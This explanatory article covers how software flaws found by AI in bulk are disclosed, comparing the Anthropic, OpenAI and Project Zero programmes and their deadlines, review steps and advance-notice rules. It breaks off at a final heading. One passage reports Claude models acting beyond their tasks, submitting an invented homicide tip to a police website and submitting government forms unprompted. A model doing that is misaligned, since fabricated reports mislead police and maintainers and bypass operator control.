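# Disclosing software flaws that AI finds in bulk: who is told, when, and who decides

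## How software flaws are reported and made public

Vulnerability disclosure is the process by which someone who discovers a security flaw in software tells those who can fix it and, eventually, the public. A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a defect that an attacker can use to do something the software should not allow, such as reading another user's files. In the usual form, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the discoverer reports the flaw privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes the details. These customs developed from the late 1980s onwards, when people found flaws one at a time. AI systems now find them by the thousand, so whoever runs such a system has to make many disclosure decisions that used to be spread among separate discoverers.

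The finder is the person or organisation that discovers a flaw and first controls who knows about it. Vendors fix flaws in commercial products, and maintainers, who are often volunteers, fix them in open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Sometimes a third party, called a coordinator, passes reports between finders and those who must fix the flaw. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, everyone involved repeatedly asks what they should do with what they know, and who else needs to know what, and when. The process ends when they have nothing more to do and nobody else needs to be told.

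### One flaw, from discovery to update

In April 2021 a customer of a web-hosting business complained about a corrupt log file. Max Kellermann, a programmer there, repaired the file by hand, but the complaints kept coming. As Kellermann recounts in *The Dirty Pipe Vulnerability*, a scan of the whole disk found 37 damaged files from the previous three months. On 19 February 2022 Kellermann traced the damage to a bug in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers and on Android phones. The bug let ordinary users overwrite files they were only allowed to read, which they could use to take over the machine.

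The finder then has to choose whom to tell and how much detail to send. Kellermann wrote to the kernel's security team the next day, and to the Android security team a day later, after reproducing the flaw on a Google Pixel 6 phone. He sent a description, a working exploit (code that carries out the attack) and a proposed fix. This detail makes it easier for the recipients to triage the report, which means checking whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether they already know of it. Many reports fail at this stage because they are too vague for anyone to reproduce the problem.

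A finder who cannot reach the vendor, or gets no answer, can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. CERT/CC checks the report first and may turn down even a valid one because the flaw is minor or staff time is short. If it accepts the report, it contacts the vendor and plans a publication date. It typically circulates a draft advisory, the public notice describing the flaw and its fix, one or two weeks before that date. CERT/CC makes the final decision on what it publishes, but the finder remains "the owner of the vulnerability information" and may publish independently at any time.

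While a fix is being prepared, the people who know about the flaw usually agree to keep it secret for a set period, called an embargo. This is harder for open-source projects because the fix itself is public. On 21 February, at the suggestion of Linus Torvalds and two other kernel developers, Kellermann posted the Dirty Pipe patch to the kernel's public mailing list without mentioning that it closed a security hole. Fixed versions of Linux came out on 23 February, and Google merged the fix into Android's kernel the next day. For two weeks, the fix was public but the reason for it was not. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, considers a public source-code patch usually equivalent to publishing the flaw, because attackers study patches to work out what they repair (Project Zero, 2019).

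On 28 February Kellermann notified linux-distros, a private mailing list for the companies and projects that package Linux for users, so that they could prepare updates. He made the flaw public on 7 March, 15 days after the first report. The finder also decides how long to wait before publishing and whether to grant an extension to a vendor that asks for one. There was little need for an extension in this case, because a fix was out three days after the report.

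The published flaw has the number CVE-2022-0847. A CVE record is a public identifier for a flaw, which the vendor often assigns if it has the authority to do so. CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* explains that the US National Vulnerability Database takes in CVE records, scanning tools draw on the database, and administrators run the scanners to learn which of their machines need updating. Administrators are far less likely to install a fix if the vendor releases it without a CVE number or a mention in the release notes. The finder also decides how much to publish at this stage, from a short description with a remedy to the full analysis with exploit code. CERT/CC advises publishing at least enough to make people act.

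Users are safe only once they have installed the update. The delay between the release of a fix and its installation is called the patch gap. According to The Stack, a technology news site, some vendors were still working on patches for Dirty Pipe, a Linux kernel flaw, in the week of publication. Tim Willis of Project Zero (2025) describes an earlier delay, the "upstream patch gap", when the original project has a fix but the companies that build products on its code have not yet shipped it to their users.

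### The quarrel over publication

Kellermann's approach, disclosing privately first and publicly later, is now so common that it hardly seems like a choice, but it won out over two others. CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* describes these as the extremes, in which a finder either publishes everything immediately or never tells anyone.

The simple case for keeping a flaw secret is that attackers are less likely to learn of it if few people know. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* notes that vendors have had other reasons too, including protecting trade secrets and avoiding bad press. The security engineer Eric Rescorla made a more careful argument in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). Rescorla reasoned that if a well-meaning finder keeps quiet, the flaw leads to no break-ins until an attacker finds it independently or somebody else reveals it. Silence therefore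 does little harm if rediscovery, the independent discovery of the same flaw by someone else, is rare. Rescorla also looked for signs that finding and fixing flaws was using up the supply. In *Paper announcement*, a post to the Bugtraq mailing list, Rescorla wrote that the data could not exclude a constant rate of discovery in any given piece of software over long periods. If software was not getting noticeably better, there was no reason to believe that publication lowered the overall cost of intrusions.

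Rescorla's argument was weakest on the rediscovery rate, which is how often someone else independently finds the same bug. One correspondent objected that, in his experience, the bugs he found were ones that others were likely to find too. Rescorla agreed that the question was open and had been studied too little.

Supporters of full disclosure, the immediate publication of all details of a flaw, pointed to how vendors had behaved when flaws were kept secret. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), the security writer Bruce Schneier recounted that CERT, founded in 1988, collected reports, alerted vendors and withheld the details until a fix existed. He wrote that vendors then had no reason to hurry. Some threatened the researchers instead, and many flaws stayed unfixed for years. In a 2007 essay, Schneier argued that a flaw hurts users much more than the company that wrote the software,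 so the company treats it as a public-relations problem, which publication makes acute. Companies dismissed vaguely announced flaws as "theoretical" until someone published complete details.

Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, thought that publishing detailed instructions for exploiting flaws did too much harm. Five computer worms had recently done billions of dollars of damage, and Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, pointed out that all five used flaws for which others had already published step-by-step instructions. Some worms even reused the published code and file names. Publication also hadn't frightened administrators into protecting themselves. Few people had installed the fixes, though some had been available for as much as a year.

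Culp and Schneier were arguing about different periods in the life of a flaw. Schneier pictured that life as a graph of danger against time, and called the area under the curve the "window of exposure". Culp's worms are evidence of how high the curve climbs once instructions are public, while Schneier's history is evidence of how long it runs when a vendor puts off writing a fix. Both can be right, and their proposals were fairly similar. Both wanted the finder to tell the vendor first, but Culp wanted publication to follow the fix and leave out the instructions for attack. Schneier wanted the finder to set a publication date a few weeks away and keep to it whatever the vendor did.

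Coordinated disclosure combines a private report to the vendor with the prospect of publication. Schneier warned in 2007 that giving vendors this head start is a good idea only as long as full disclosure remains a threat.

Some evidence suggests that publishing a flaw makes vendors patch it sooner. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT and the security site SecurityFocus to estimate that publication raised the probability of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. They also found that vendors moved faster on severe flaws and more slowly on flaws that CERT had not published. The size of the effect is uncertain, though. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) is a blogger's reanalysis of data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora and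 colleagues had shared. In the raw figures, public flaws waited longer for a patch than private ones, which the blogger attributed to dangerous flaws tending to be reported privately and fixed first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blogger concluded that private reporting made patches about 35% slower on average, but only about 13% slower for severe flaws, and called the quality of the model very poor. Even the direction of the effect is doubtful, because the coefficients for private reporting are positive on average, which in this type of model ordinarily means an earlier patch.

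### Deadlines

Finders whose reports had been ignored began to set a disclosure deadline, a date on which they would publish the flaw whether or not a fix existed.

CERT/CC, whose patience Schneier had blamed for the delays, adopted a deadline itself. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October 2000 it would publish every flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed, barring extenuating circumstances. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that 45 days is already tough for a large organisation and that a shorter limit would not realistically help. CERT/CC publishes sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It also reserves the right not to publish at all.

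Project Zero also adopted its deadline after its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some reported flaws were never fixed. The team then settled on 90 days, plus a 14-day grace period for vendors that commit to releasing a fix within it. Of the 1,927 flaws it counted between February 2015, when the grace period began, and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a fix. It has granted an extension beyond the grace period in ten of 2,103 cases. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, a pair of flaws in computer processors, which it kept secret for 216 days.

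These figures come from Project Zero, the team that set the rule, and have no comparison group. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline, so part of the speed may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other people reported.

The 90-day limit did not specify how long users should have to install a fix before attackers could read the details. In 2020 Project Zero tried publishing on day 90 in every case, hoping that vendors would finish early to give their customers time to update. Willis (2021) reported no significant change in how fast vendors wrote patches, and continued complaints that details came out before most users had updated. The "90 + 30" rule of 2021 therefore separated the time for writing a fix from the time for installing it. If the vendor fixes the flaw by day 90, the details appear 30 days after the fix,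 so a flaw fixed on day 40 is published on day 70. If there is no fix by day 90, the details appear at once, unless the vendor uses the grace period. In that case they appear on day 120, so a fix on day 100 leaves users 20 days to install it. For flaws that attackers are already using, the deadline is 7 days, with a possible 3 more.

Willis conceded that the extra month had a drawback for defenders, who use the technical details to judge their risk, test patches and build detection tools. Willis also expected to tighten the rule to 84 + 28 days in 2022, but 90 + 30 lasted until November 2026, when *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced shorter limits.

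By then 90 days was the common baseline, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), an overview on the disclose.io blog, although the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, allowed 120. Linux developers have always been much quicker. *Security bugs*, the Linux kernel project's instructions to finders, sets a default of about 7 days from report to publication, and the security team expects any delay to last days, "not weeks or months". A later version counts from when a sound fix exists, after which the team may hold the fix back for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

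According to a summary on the oss-security mailing list, the linux-distros list has the same two limits. But Linux kernel documentation says that its count begins with the first message to the list, even if nobody has written a fix. A finder who writes to both groups on the same day could therefore reach the linux-distros deadline before the other group's count has begun. Kellermann wrote to linux-distros only after the fix was out, and published exactly seven days later.

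Formal standards cover the same topics in more general terms. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how a vendor handles a flaw internally. The multi-party guidelines from FIRST, an international association of security response teams, cover flaws that affect several vendors.

### What the conventions took for granted

These practices suited a small number of reports. By July 2025, after about eleven years, Project Zero had recorded 2,131 flaws under the 90-day deadline, or roughly two hundred a year. At that pace, people can argue over whether a fix is complete or an extension is fair. The team's defence of publishing unfixed flaws also relied on small numbers. Project Zero reasoned that an attacker usually needs several flaws to build a working attack, and that one skilled enough to do so could find substitutes for any of them, so publishing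 "a handful of unfixed vulnerabilities" helps attackers little. It is not clear that this argument holds for hundreds of flaws. By November 2026, Silvanovich was reporting several flaws a week in products where the team had once found a few a year, and said the parts of the policy requiring negotiation with vendors were quickly becoming unmanageable.

The conventions also treated rediscovery as uncommon but too frequent to ignore. Three months of secrecy protects users only if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw in that time. If nobody else would ever find it, there would be no need for a deadline. The choice of 90 days rested partly on a guess, because Project Zero could not say how often attackers already had the flaws it reported, only that it happened regularly enough to matter.

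Finally, there were many finders, and they acted independently. A vendor might persuade one finder to stay quiet about a bug, but that agreement did not bind the next person who found it. Project Zero encouraged other researchers to set their own deadlines, and CERT/CC left finders free to publish even after they had asked for its help. If a finder waited too long or published too soon, the mistake usually concerned a single flaw.

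## From a decision about one flaw to a rule for thousands

Kellermann made each decision about disclosing Dirty Pipe as it came up: whom to tell, in what order, and when to publish. An operator, meaning whoever runs a flaw-finding AI system and holds its findings, cannot decide case by case for thousands of flaws, so it writes rules instead.

A disclosure programme applies one set of rules to every finding instead of deciding each case separately. The rules exist before anyone finds the flaw, and they cover all findings, including those that nobody has checked or reported yet. Under a programme, an outsider who knows the rules and the facts about a flaw can predict who will get the report, after what checks, and when the details will come out, whereas for Dirty Pipe the outsider would have had to ask Kellermann.

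A disclosure programme can exist without AI or large numbers of flaws. Project Zero was already running one when its human researchers reported comparatively few flaws under a standard deadline. Whether something counts as a programme is also a matter of degree, since operators' published policies still leave some decisions to people's judgment.

### What changes when a rule takes over

Under a rule, every vendor gets the same treatment and knows in advance what it will be. In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, the vendor, the product and when the deadline would expire. Willis expected some vendors to find the attention unwelcome, but thought the benefits of a "fair, simple, consistent and transparent policy" outweighed the inconvenience. A team deciding flaw by flaw might have exempted those vendors, but would then have had to explain to the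 others why they were not exempt.

The drawback of a rule is that a mistake in it affects every case it covers. A deadline that suits a website, which its owner can update in an afternoon, may be far too short for a power station's control system. Operators deal with this by adding exceptions, and each exception gives a decision back to a person. For example, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the policy for flaws that its Claude AI models find, lets the company delay publication for a "compelling security-related reason", extend a deadline for a maintainer who is making progress, or adjust it when a fix is exceptionally complex. Clauses that allow more discretion make the outcome harder for outsiders to predict.

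A programme also gives one operator decisions that used to belong to many finders. On 5 November 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received an automated e-mail from Anthropic that reported 45 vulnerabilities, all under one policy. When Anthropic changes its policy, the change also affects many reports. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) shortened the deadlines for all the human-reviewed reports the company will send from January 2027 onwards.

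An operator can lose control of a finding, though, if somebody else discovers the flaw too. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), thought that other people with capable models would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately if the project had not asked for the scan. Until others find the flaws, the operator can still choose whether curl receives 45 reports together or over a year, and whether it hears before or after other projects.

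A finder with one suspected flaw checks it and then thinks about disclosure. An AI system can produce suspected flaws much faster than people can check them, so most of them wait in a queue. While a flaw waits, it has no report, deadline or fix. Ordering the queue may look like scheduling, but whoever does it decides whose users get protection first.

### Anthropic's process, step by step

Anthropic publishes running counts for its programme, so readers can follow findings from the model to the fix. The figures here are as of 2 November 2026 and cover flaws that Claude models found in open-source software over the preceding year.

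The models had produced 37,966 candidates. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, a candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before anyone has checked it, so some will turn out to be false alarms or flaws that maintainers already know about.

Six outside security firms review the candidates for Anthropic. They try to reproduce each problem, judge whether it is a real flaw and how serious it is, and write a report for the maintainer of each real one. By November they had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about one in six, and judged 6,009 of them real, or 94.2%, which Anthropic calls the true positive rate.

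That rate is good evidence that Claude seldom reports a bug that doesn't exist. It is weaker evidence that the findings are useful, because the 6,009 include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code is hard to reach. In a smaller test, described in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), penetration testers, professionals who break into systems with the owners' permission, assessed 97 findings of high or critical severity from 48 projects. One was invalid, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure. By the dashboard's method of counting, 99% of the findings were real. Excluding the duplicates lowers the figure to 88%.

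The 94.2% figure also may not hold for the 31,590 candidates that the firms have not reviewed. Anthropic gives priority to critical and high-severity flaws, so the reviewed findings are not a random sample, and the rest may contain a larger share of false alarms.

Maintainers had received 1,862 reports that the firms had reviewed. Duplicates account for part of the gap between this number and the 6,009 confirmed findings. But Anthropic acknowledges that it is also holding many flaws that it or the firms have confirmed and that it lacks the capacity to report.

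Anthropic sent a further 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without the firms' check, and the dashboard carries a warning that these may contain false positives. The two routes together account for 5,087 reports to 680 projects, an average of about 7.5 per project. Anthropic calls all of these flaws "disclosed", meaning that it has told the maintainer, not the public.

The total had been higher a month earlier. Anthropic lowered it after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated each other, and it also stopped counting some that it had withdrawn. The count of direct reports fell in the same update, but Anthropic lists no such fall for reports that had gone through the firms. This suggests that much of the duplication was among the unchecked direct reports, though new reports that month could have hidden some removals.

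Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, or 71%. Any response counted as an acknowledgement, whether or not the maintainer agreed there was a flaw. Maintainers had patched 629, or 12%, meaning a fix had appeared in the project's own code after the report, though users may not have installed it yet. The low share of patches partly reflects timing, since a report sent in late October could hardly have led to a fix by 2 November.

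Anthropic also counts 733 identifiers, made up of 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub Security Advisories, which are notices on the site where many open-source projects keep their code. One flaw can have both kinds of identifier, so the total is not the number of flaws. It is not the number of fixes either, because some maintainers ship a fix without publishing an advisory, a choice Anthropic leaves to them.

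### The reports that skipped the firms

Direct reports made up about 63% of the total. Anthropic writes in its policy that every report "generally reflects a finding that a human security researcher has reviewed and confirmed". The November revision of the deadlines did not change this part of the policy.

The two can be partly reconciled. Direct reports lacked the firms' independent check, but Anthropic's own staff may have reviewed some of them, and others went to maintainers who had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic does not publish how many of the 3,225 direct reports fall into each group, so 63% is an upper limit on the share of all reports that no person checked before sending. For most reports to have had human review, Anthropic's staff would need to have checked at least 682 of the direct ones, and "generally" seems to mean more than a bare majority. The policy's wording describes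 the reviewed route well but is a poor guide to what a maintainer picked at random would have received.

The direct route exists because people had become the slowest part of the process. Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (8 October 2026) that it had found over 29,000 candidates in six months and reviewed about 6,000 by hand. At that pace, checking the 31,590 candidates left in November would take more than two and a half years, even if Claude found no new ones.

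Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, the service that sent curl its 45 reports. Projects that enrol receive the model's findings without human review, and their maintainers check them. In the accompanying analysis, 44 of curl's reports were low severity and one was medium, and there were also 23 ordinary bugs. Those 44 might have waited for years in a queue that takes the most serious flaws first, but curl bypassed the queue by enrolling.

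Not every project can do this. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* lists selection criteria that include exposure to remote attack, how many people and projects depend on the software, and how critical it is to security. New projects do not usually qualify, and the service is meant for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. On the reviewed route, too, Anthropic considers how many reports a maintainer already has, as well as how severe the flaw is.

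This is a sensible way to avoid sending volunteers more reports than they have time to read, since unread reports don't protect users. But two equally dangerous flaws can wait for different lengths of time because one project has more staff than the other. The users of the understaffed project had no part in that decision and probably don't know about it. Outsiders also cannot see most of the queue, because the public ledger of digital fingerprints that Anthropic keeps for later checking had 7,349 entries, compared with 37,966 candidates.

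### What the rule, the person and the model each decide

Other operators have divided the work differently. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its rules in June 2025, when its systems had already found previously unknown flaws in other people's software. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company wrote that it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones. The later version, *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), dates from that September. Google Project Zero (2019) wrote its rules for human researchers and has updated them since, but Willis's 2025 trial also covered Big Sleep, an AI system that the team built with Google DeepMind to find flaws.

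| Programme | What the rule settles | What people decide | What the model supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reviewed reports | Default deadlines; when to call in a coordinator; labels on AI findings | Whether the flaw is real; its severity; extensions | The candidate, a first severity rating and, where possible, a patch |
| Anthropic, OSS Scanner | Unreviewed reports go only to projects that enrol | Anthropic admits projects; maintainers check the findings | An explanation, steps to reproduce the flaw, a severity rating and sometimes a patch |
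| OpenAI | An engineer reviews every report; the first report is private | Whether the report is accurate; when to publish | Suspected flaws from AI analysis of code |
| Google Project Zero | The deadline and the publication date | Whether to grant a short extension; how to answer a vendor that refuses to fix | Findings from Big Sleep |

Severity ratings matter more in a programme than they did for a single flaw. They help determine which findings get attention first, and under Anthropic's newer rules they also determine the deadline. Claude rates each finding first, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. Anthropic has compared Claude's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings, and they matched exactly in 88% of cases.

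Agreement was much worse at the top of the scale. Claude rated 302 findings critical, and the firms lowered 132 of them, mostly to high. Anthropic attributes the lower ratings to context that Claude lacks, such as a project's own rules about what counts as serious. A rating that is too high wastes a reviewer's time, but one that is too low could leave a dangerous flaw at the back of the queue. Claude rated only 34 of the compared findings low, too few to estimate an error rate, and the firms considered three of those critical. The comparison also can't include flaws that no firm has reviewed, and the most serious flaws that Claude rated too low would be among them.

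The maintainer comes last in this sequence but has the most authority over severity. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating when they disagree, but if attackers are using a flaw, a much shorter deadline applies whatever the maintainer thinks. The maintainer also decides what to do with a suggested patch. Anthropic labels the patch with its origin and offers to help turn it into a proper fix.

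OpenAI's central rule is that a person must look at every report. If an automated system found the flaw, a security engineer checks the report before it goes out. If an engineer found it, a second engineer checks the report. A program manager keeps the records and deals with vendors. The policy lists AI analysis as one way of finding flaws and allows OpenAI to credit a system or agent with the discovery, but it doesn't let the model make any decisions.

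OpenAI runs a programme for checking and sending reports, but decides about publication case by case. It usually waits for the vendor's consent and commits to no fixed timetable. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if it cannot reach the vendor or the vendor has not acted diligently, or if publication is essential to protect the public interest or OpenAI itself. Somebody has to judge whether each of these conditions holds. An outsider could predict that an engineer will review a given flaw, but not when OpenAI will publish it.

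The policy also has a member of the disclosure team check whether OpenAI uses the affected software and, if so, bring in the relevant internal teams. This step affects who gets protection first. Project Zero restricts early access more tightly. Before publication, usually only its own members and a few engineers who work with it part-time can read a report, unless the flaw is in a Google product. By default, it declines requests for a copy from other affected organisations.

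OpenAI lists "high scale, low friction" among its principles, which is hard to reconcile with a compulsory review by an engineer. Anthropic's experience suggests what happens when there are more findings than reviewers can handle. OpenAI seems to expect something similar, since it anticipates that its procedures will change substantially as security testing becomes more automated.

Google Project Zero leaves the least to judgment once it has sent a report. Each report contains the same statement of the deadline, so the vendor can work out the publication date. *Reporting Transparency*, Project Zero's public list of pending reports, includes two sent to Apple on 30 October 2026. Both deadlines expire 90 days later, on 28 January 2027. Software on either side could calculate that date and act on it without any correspondence.

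People still have to decide whether a vendor's promise to deliver a fix within the grace period is good enough, and to respond when a vendor refuses to fix a flaw. In that case Google Project Zero treats the flaw as an ordinary bug and publishes the details at once, along with its own assessment of the vendor's reasons. These decisions take time when reports multiply, and Silvanovich's complaint in November 2026 was about this kind of negotiation. A rule that both sides can automate avoids the problem only for the question of when to publish, and does not help anyone decide which of 30,000 candidates to check first.

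### Cases at the edge of the definition

Automatic reporting is older than the language models. Google started OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to test open-source projects that sign up. It runs fuzzers, which are programs that feed software huge numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks. The system files a private report when it finds a new crash, tests later versions to see whether the crash has gone, and publishes the report after a set time. Google's syzbot has done similar work on the Linux kernel since 2017, but it sends its reports to public mailing lists. Both are disclosure programmes, and in some ways purer examples than Anthropic's, because they can take a bug from discovery to publication with hardly any human judgment on the finder's side. Syzbot also shows that a programme need not involve secrecy, since its rule is close to full disclosure.

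Stenberg describes OSS Scanner as inspired by OSS-Fuzz, and Anthropic borrowed the older service's admission criteria, but the two services send different kinds of evidence. A maintainer who receives a crash report can run the same input and watch the program fail. A language model may instead report that an attacker could get around a login check, and someone then has to follow the argument and decide whether it fits how people use the software. Pogorelec notes Anthropic's warning that its reports can be wrong about a project's security assumptions. The difference shrinks when the model can demonstrate the attack. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done for an engineer", since the engineer can verify it right away.

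Mass notification resembles a disclosure programme but doesn't involve deciding whether to reveal a flaw. After Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, was announced in 2014, researchers scanned the internet for servers that still had it and e-mailed the people responsible for them. They applied one rule to a huge number of cases, and the order of their e-mails affected who got help first. But the flaw was already public and a fix existed, so they were working on the patch gap by telling people which machines needed the fix. Scanning for an unpublished flaw would be different, because the scan itself could give the flaw away.

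A single researcher might run a publicly available model on someone else's code over a weekend and find a dozen flaws. The researcher holds the findings and is therefore the operator, and the company behind the model only supplies the tool. If the researcher decides how to disclose each flaw separately, this is case-by-case disclosure, however much of the work the AI did. If a script reports everything under a fixed deadline, it is a programme, though a small one, because the definition depends on how the operator makes decisions. The size of the stock determines how much those decisions matter, since a bad rule here would affect a dozen flaws instead of thousands.

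Commercial scanners can remove the outside finder. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a product that scans a customer's own code and gives, for each finding, the model's confidence that the flaw is real, its severity, its likely impact, steps to reproduce it and instructions for a patch. This is most of what a human finder would put in a report. But a customer who wrote the code is both finder and vendor, so they have nobody to report to and only need to decide when to tell users.

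The hardest case is a model that decides on its own to send a report. OSS Scanner e-mailed curl automatically, but curl had enrolled, and Anthropic had already decided that enrolled projects would receive such e-mails. A model with internet access could also contact a maintainer when nobody had planned for it to. An incident outside security research shows how this can happen.

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted an invented tip about a real killing through a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website. The model's task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched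 "the description", although the website gave no description of the killer.

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions "did not rule out form submissions", the company later said. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police first learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, and called the delay unacceptable.

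A maintainer's security contact form is much like a police tip form. If the model had sent a maintainer an invented flaw in the same way, it would have been acting outside any disclosure programme, because no rule covered the submission. The model would have made a case-by-case decision on its own. The recipient's spam filter was the only safeguard against the false tip reaching a detective, and many open-source maintainers have no staff to sort their mail.

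One run of a small model on an odd task is weak evidence of how often this would happen in security work. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). But the gap in the instructions may not have been the whole problem. Fortune also reports that, in a separate incident, a Claude model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. So adding "do not submit forms" to a list of prohibitions might not be enough. Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

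## Which defenders are told before the public

Kellermann told three groups about Dirty Pipe before he published it. The kernel's security team and the Android team could fix the code, and the companies on the linux-distros list could prepare updates for their users. Banks and hospitals that ran Linux learned of the flaw on 7 March, at the same time as attackers and the rest of the public. Advance notice means telling chosen users or defenders before the public. An operator with thousands of findings needs a rule for who gets it.

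### What a recipient can do with a warning

Operators usually first tell the people who can fix the flaw. Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator if a maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days. If the same mistake affects many projects, the company aims to notify all of them before publication. OpenAI also starts with the vendor or maintainer. However, it reserves the right to tell organizations that collect and share vulnerability information, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), without the vendor's consent or instead of telling the vendor.

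Cloud providers, Linux distributors and security firms can protect many users at once. A cloud provider patches its own servers, and a security firm adds a rule to its products that blocks the attack. Warning one such company may protect millions of people, but only its own customers. Its competitors' customers stay exposed, so the warning also gives the company a commercial advantage.

Banks, power companies and hospitals have a lot to lose but usually can't repair the software themselves. They can disconnect a vulnerable machine, restrict access to it, watch for signs of an attack or have staff ready for when the patch arrives. If none of that is practical, an early warning helps them little. There are also many of them, and each protects mainly itself and the people it serves.

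When vendors get short notice of a flaw, their customers can be left without a fix, as happened with Java4Shell. In November 2026 CISA urged immediate patching of this critical Java flaw, which could let attackers run their own code without logging in. PYMNTS's *Critical Java Vulnerability Raises New Security Concerns for Banks* (2026) reports that Cisco identified 25 affected products and was still working on fixes for several of them. Customers of those products knew about the danger but had no patch to install. Telling Cisco earlier might have shortened their wait, but more people would have known about the flaw for longer before it became public.

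### Findings, and the model that produces them

An operator can share its findings or the model that produces them. A finding concerns one flaw and loses most of its value to an attacker once users have installed the fix. Someone with the model can keep searching any software whose code they can get, including other people's. An organisation that does this becomes a finder and has its own disclosure decisions to make. It may also find a flaw that is already in the operator's queue, and so get advance notice without anyone having decided to give it.

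However, having access to a model doesn't mean a defender will be told about flaws that other people find. Cisco had been able to use Anthropic's Mythos model since April, but a security firm called Calif discovered Java4Shell using OpenAI's Codex. PYMNTS reports that the discovery took an hour and less than $200 of computing.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives its members access to the model, but Anthropic's policy for flaws it finds itself does not provide for sharing the details with them early. By default, a bank learns those details when the public does, unless the maintainer or another finder tells it first.

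### The arithmetic of a leak

Any organisation that knows about an unfixed flaw might leak it through a careless e-mail, a dishonest employee or a break-in. Suppose that *n* organisations are told, and that each has the same probability *p* of leaking the flaw before the fix is ready, independently of the others. The probability that they all keep the secret is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

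If *p* is 0.1%, the chance is about 5% with 50 recipients and 18% with 200. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured *p*, and the chance depends heavily on it.

| Assumed risk | 50 recipients | 200 recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% for each organisation | 5% | 18% |
| 1% for each organisation | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% for each organisation, plus a 5% risk from a supplier they all share | 10% | 22% |

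If each organisation independently has a chance *p* of leaking, telling one more when *n* already know adds *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* to the overall chance of a leak. At a *p* of 0.1%, that is a little under 0.1 percentage points, whether the added organisation is Amazon's cloud business or a single clinic. But telling the cloud business protects far more people. A rule based only on leak risk and the number of people protected will therefore favour large companies, even if nobody intends it.

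The calculation gives the chance of a leak, but the damage depends on how many flaws each recipient holds. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 4,458 flaws for which it knew of no patch. Some of those may be false alarms, and maintainers may have quietly fixed others. If an operator sent the whole list to 200 organisations, it would run an 18% risk of exposing up to 4,458 flaws. If it sent each flaw only to the five organisations that needed it most, and the flaws were spread evenly, each organisation would hold about 111. The chance that at least one of them leaks would still be 18%, but a typical leak would expose about 111 flaws.

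That example is invented, but the six outside firms that check Anthropic's candidates do hold real findings in bulk. They have reviewed 6,376, an average of more than a thousand each. Leaking many flaws together is also worse than leaking them separately, because a working attack usually needs several flaws and a single list could supply them all.

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. Organisations use the same contractors, email services and security products, so one break-in can expose several of them. If all the risk came from a single shared supplier, the formula would overstate the chance of a leak, because the 200 organisations would have only one weak point between them. More often, the supplier adds to each organisation's own risk, as in the last row of the table. Telling 50 organisations instead of 200 then helps less than the formula suggests, because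 those 50 still use the supplier.

*p* also varies between organisations. An organisation that lets 5,000 employees see a finding is a bigger risk than one that lets five see it, and attackers will concentrate on organisations they know are told early.

### Earlier circles

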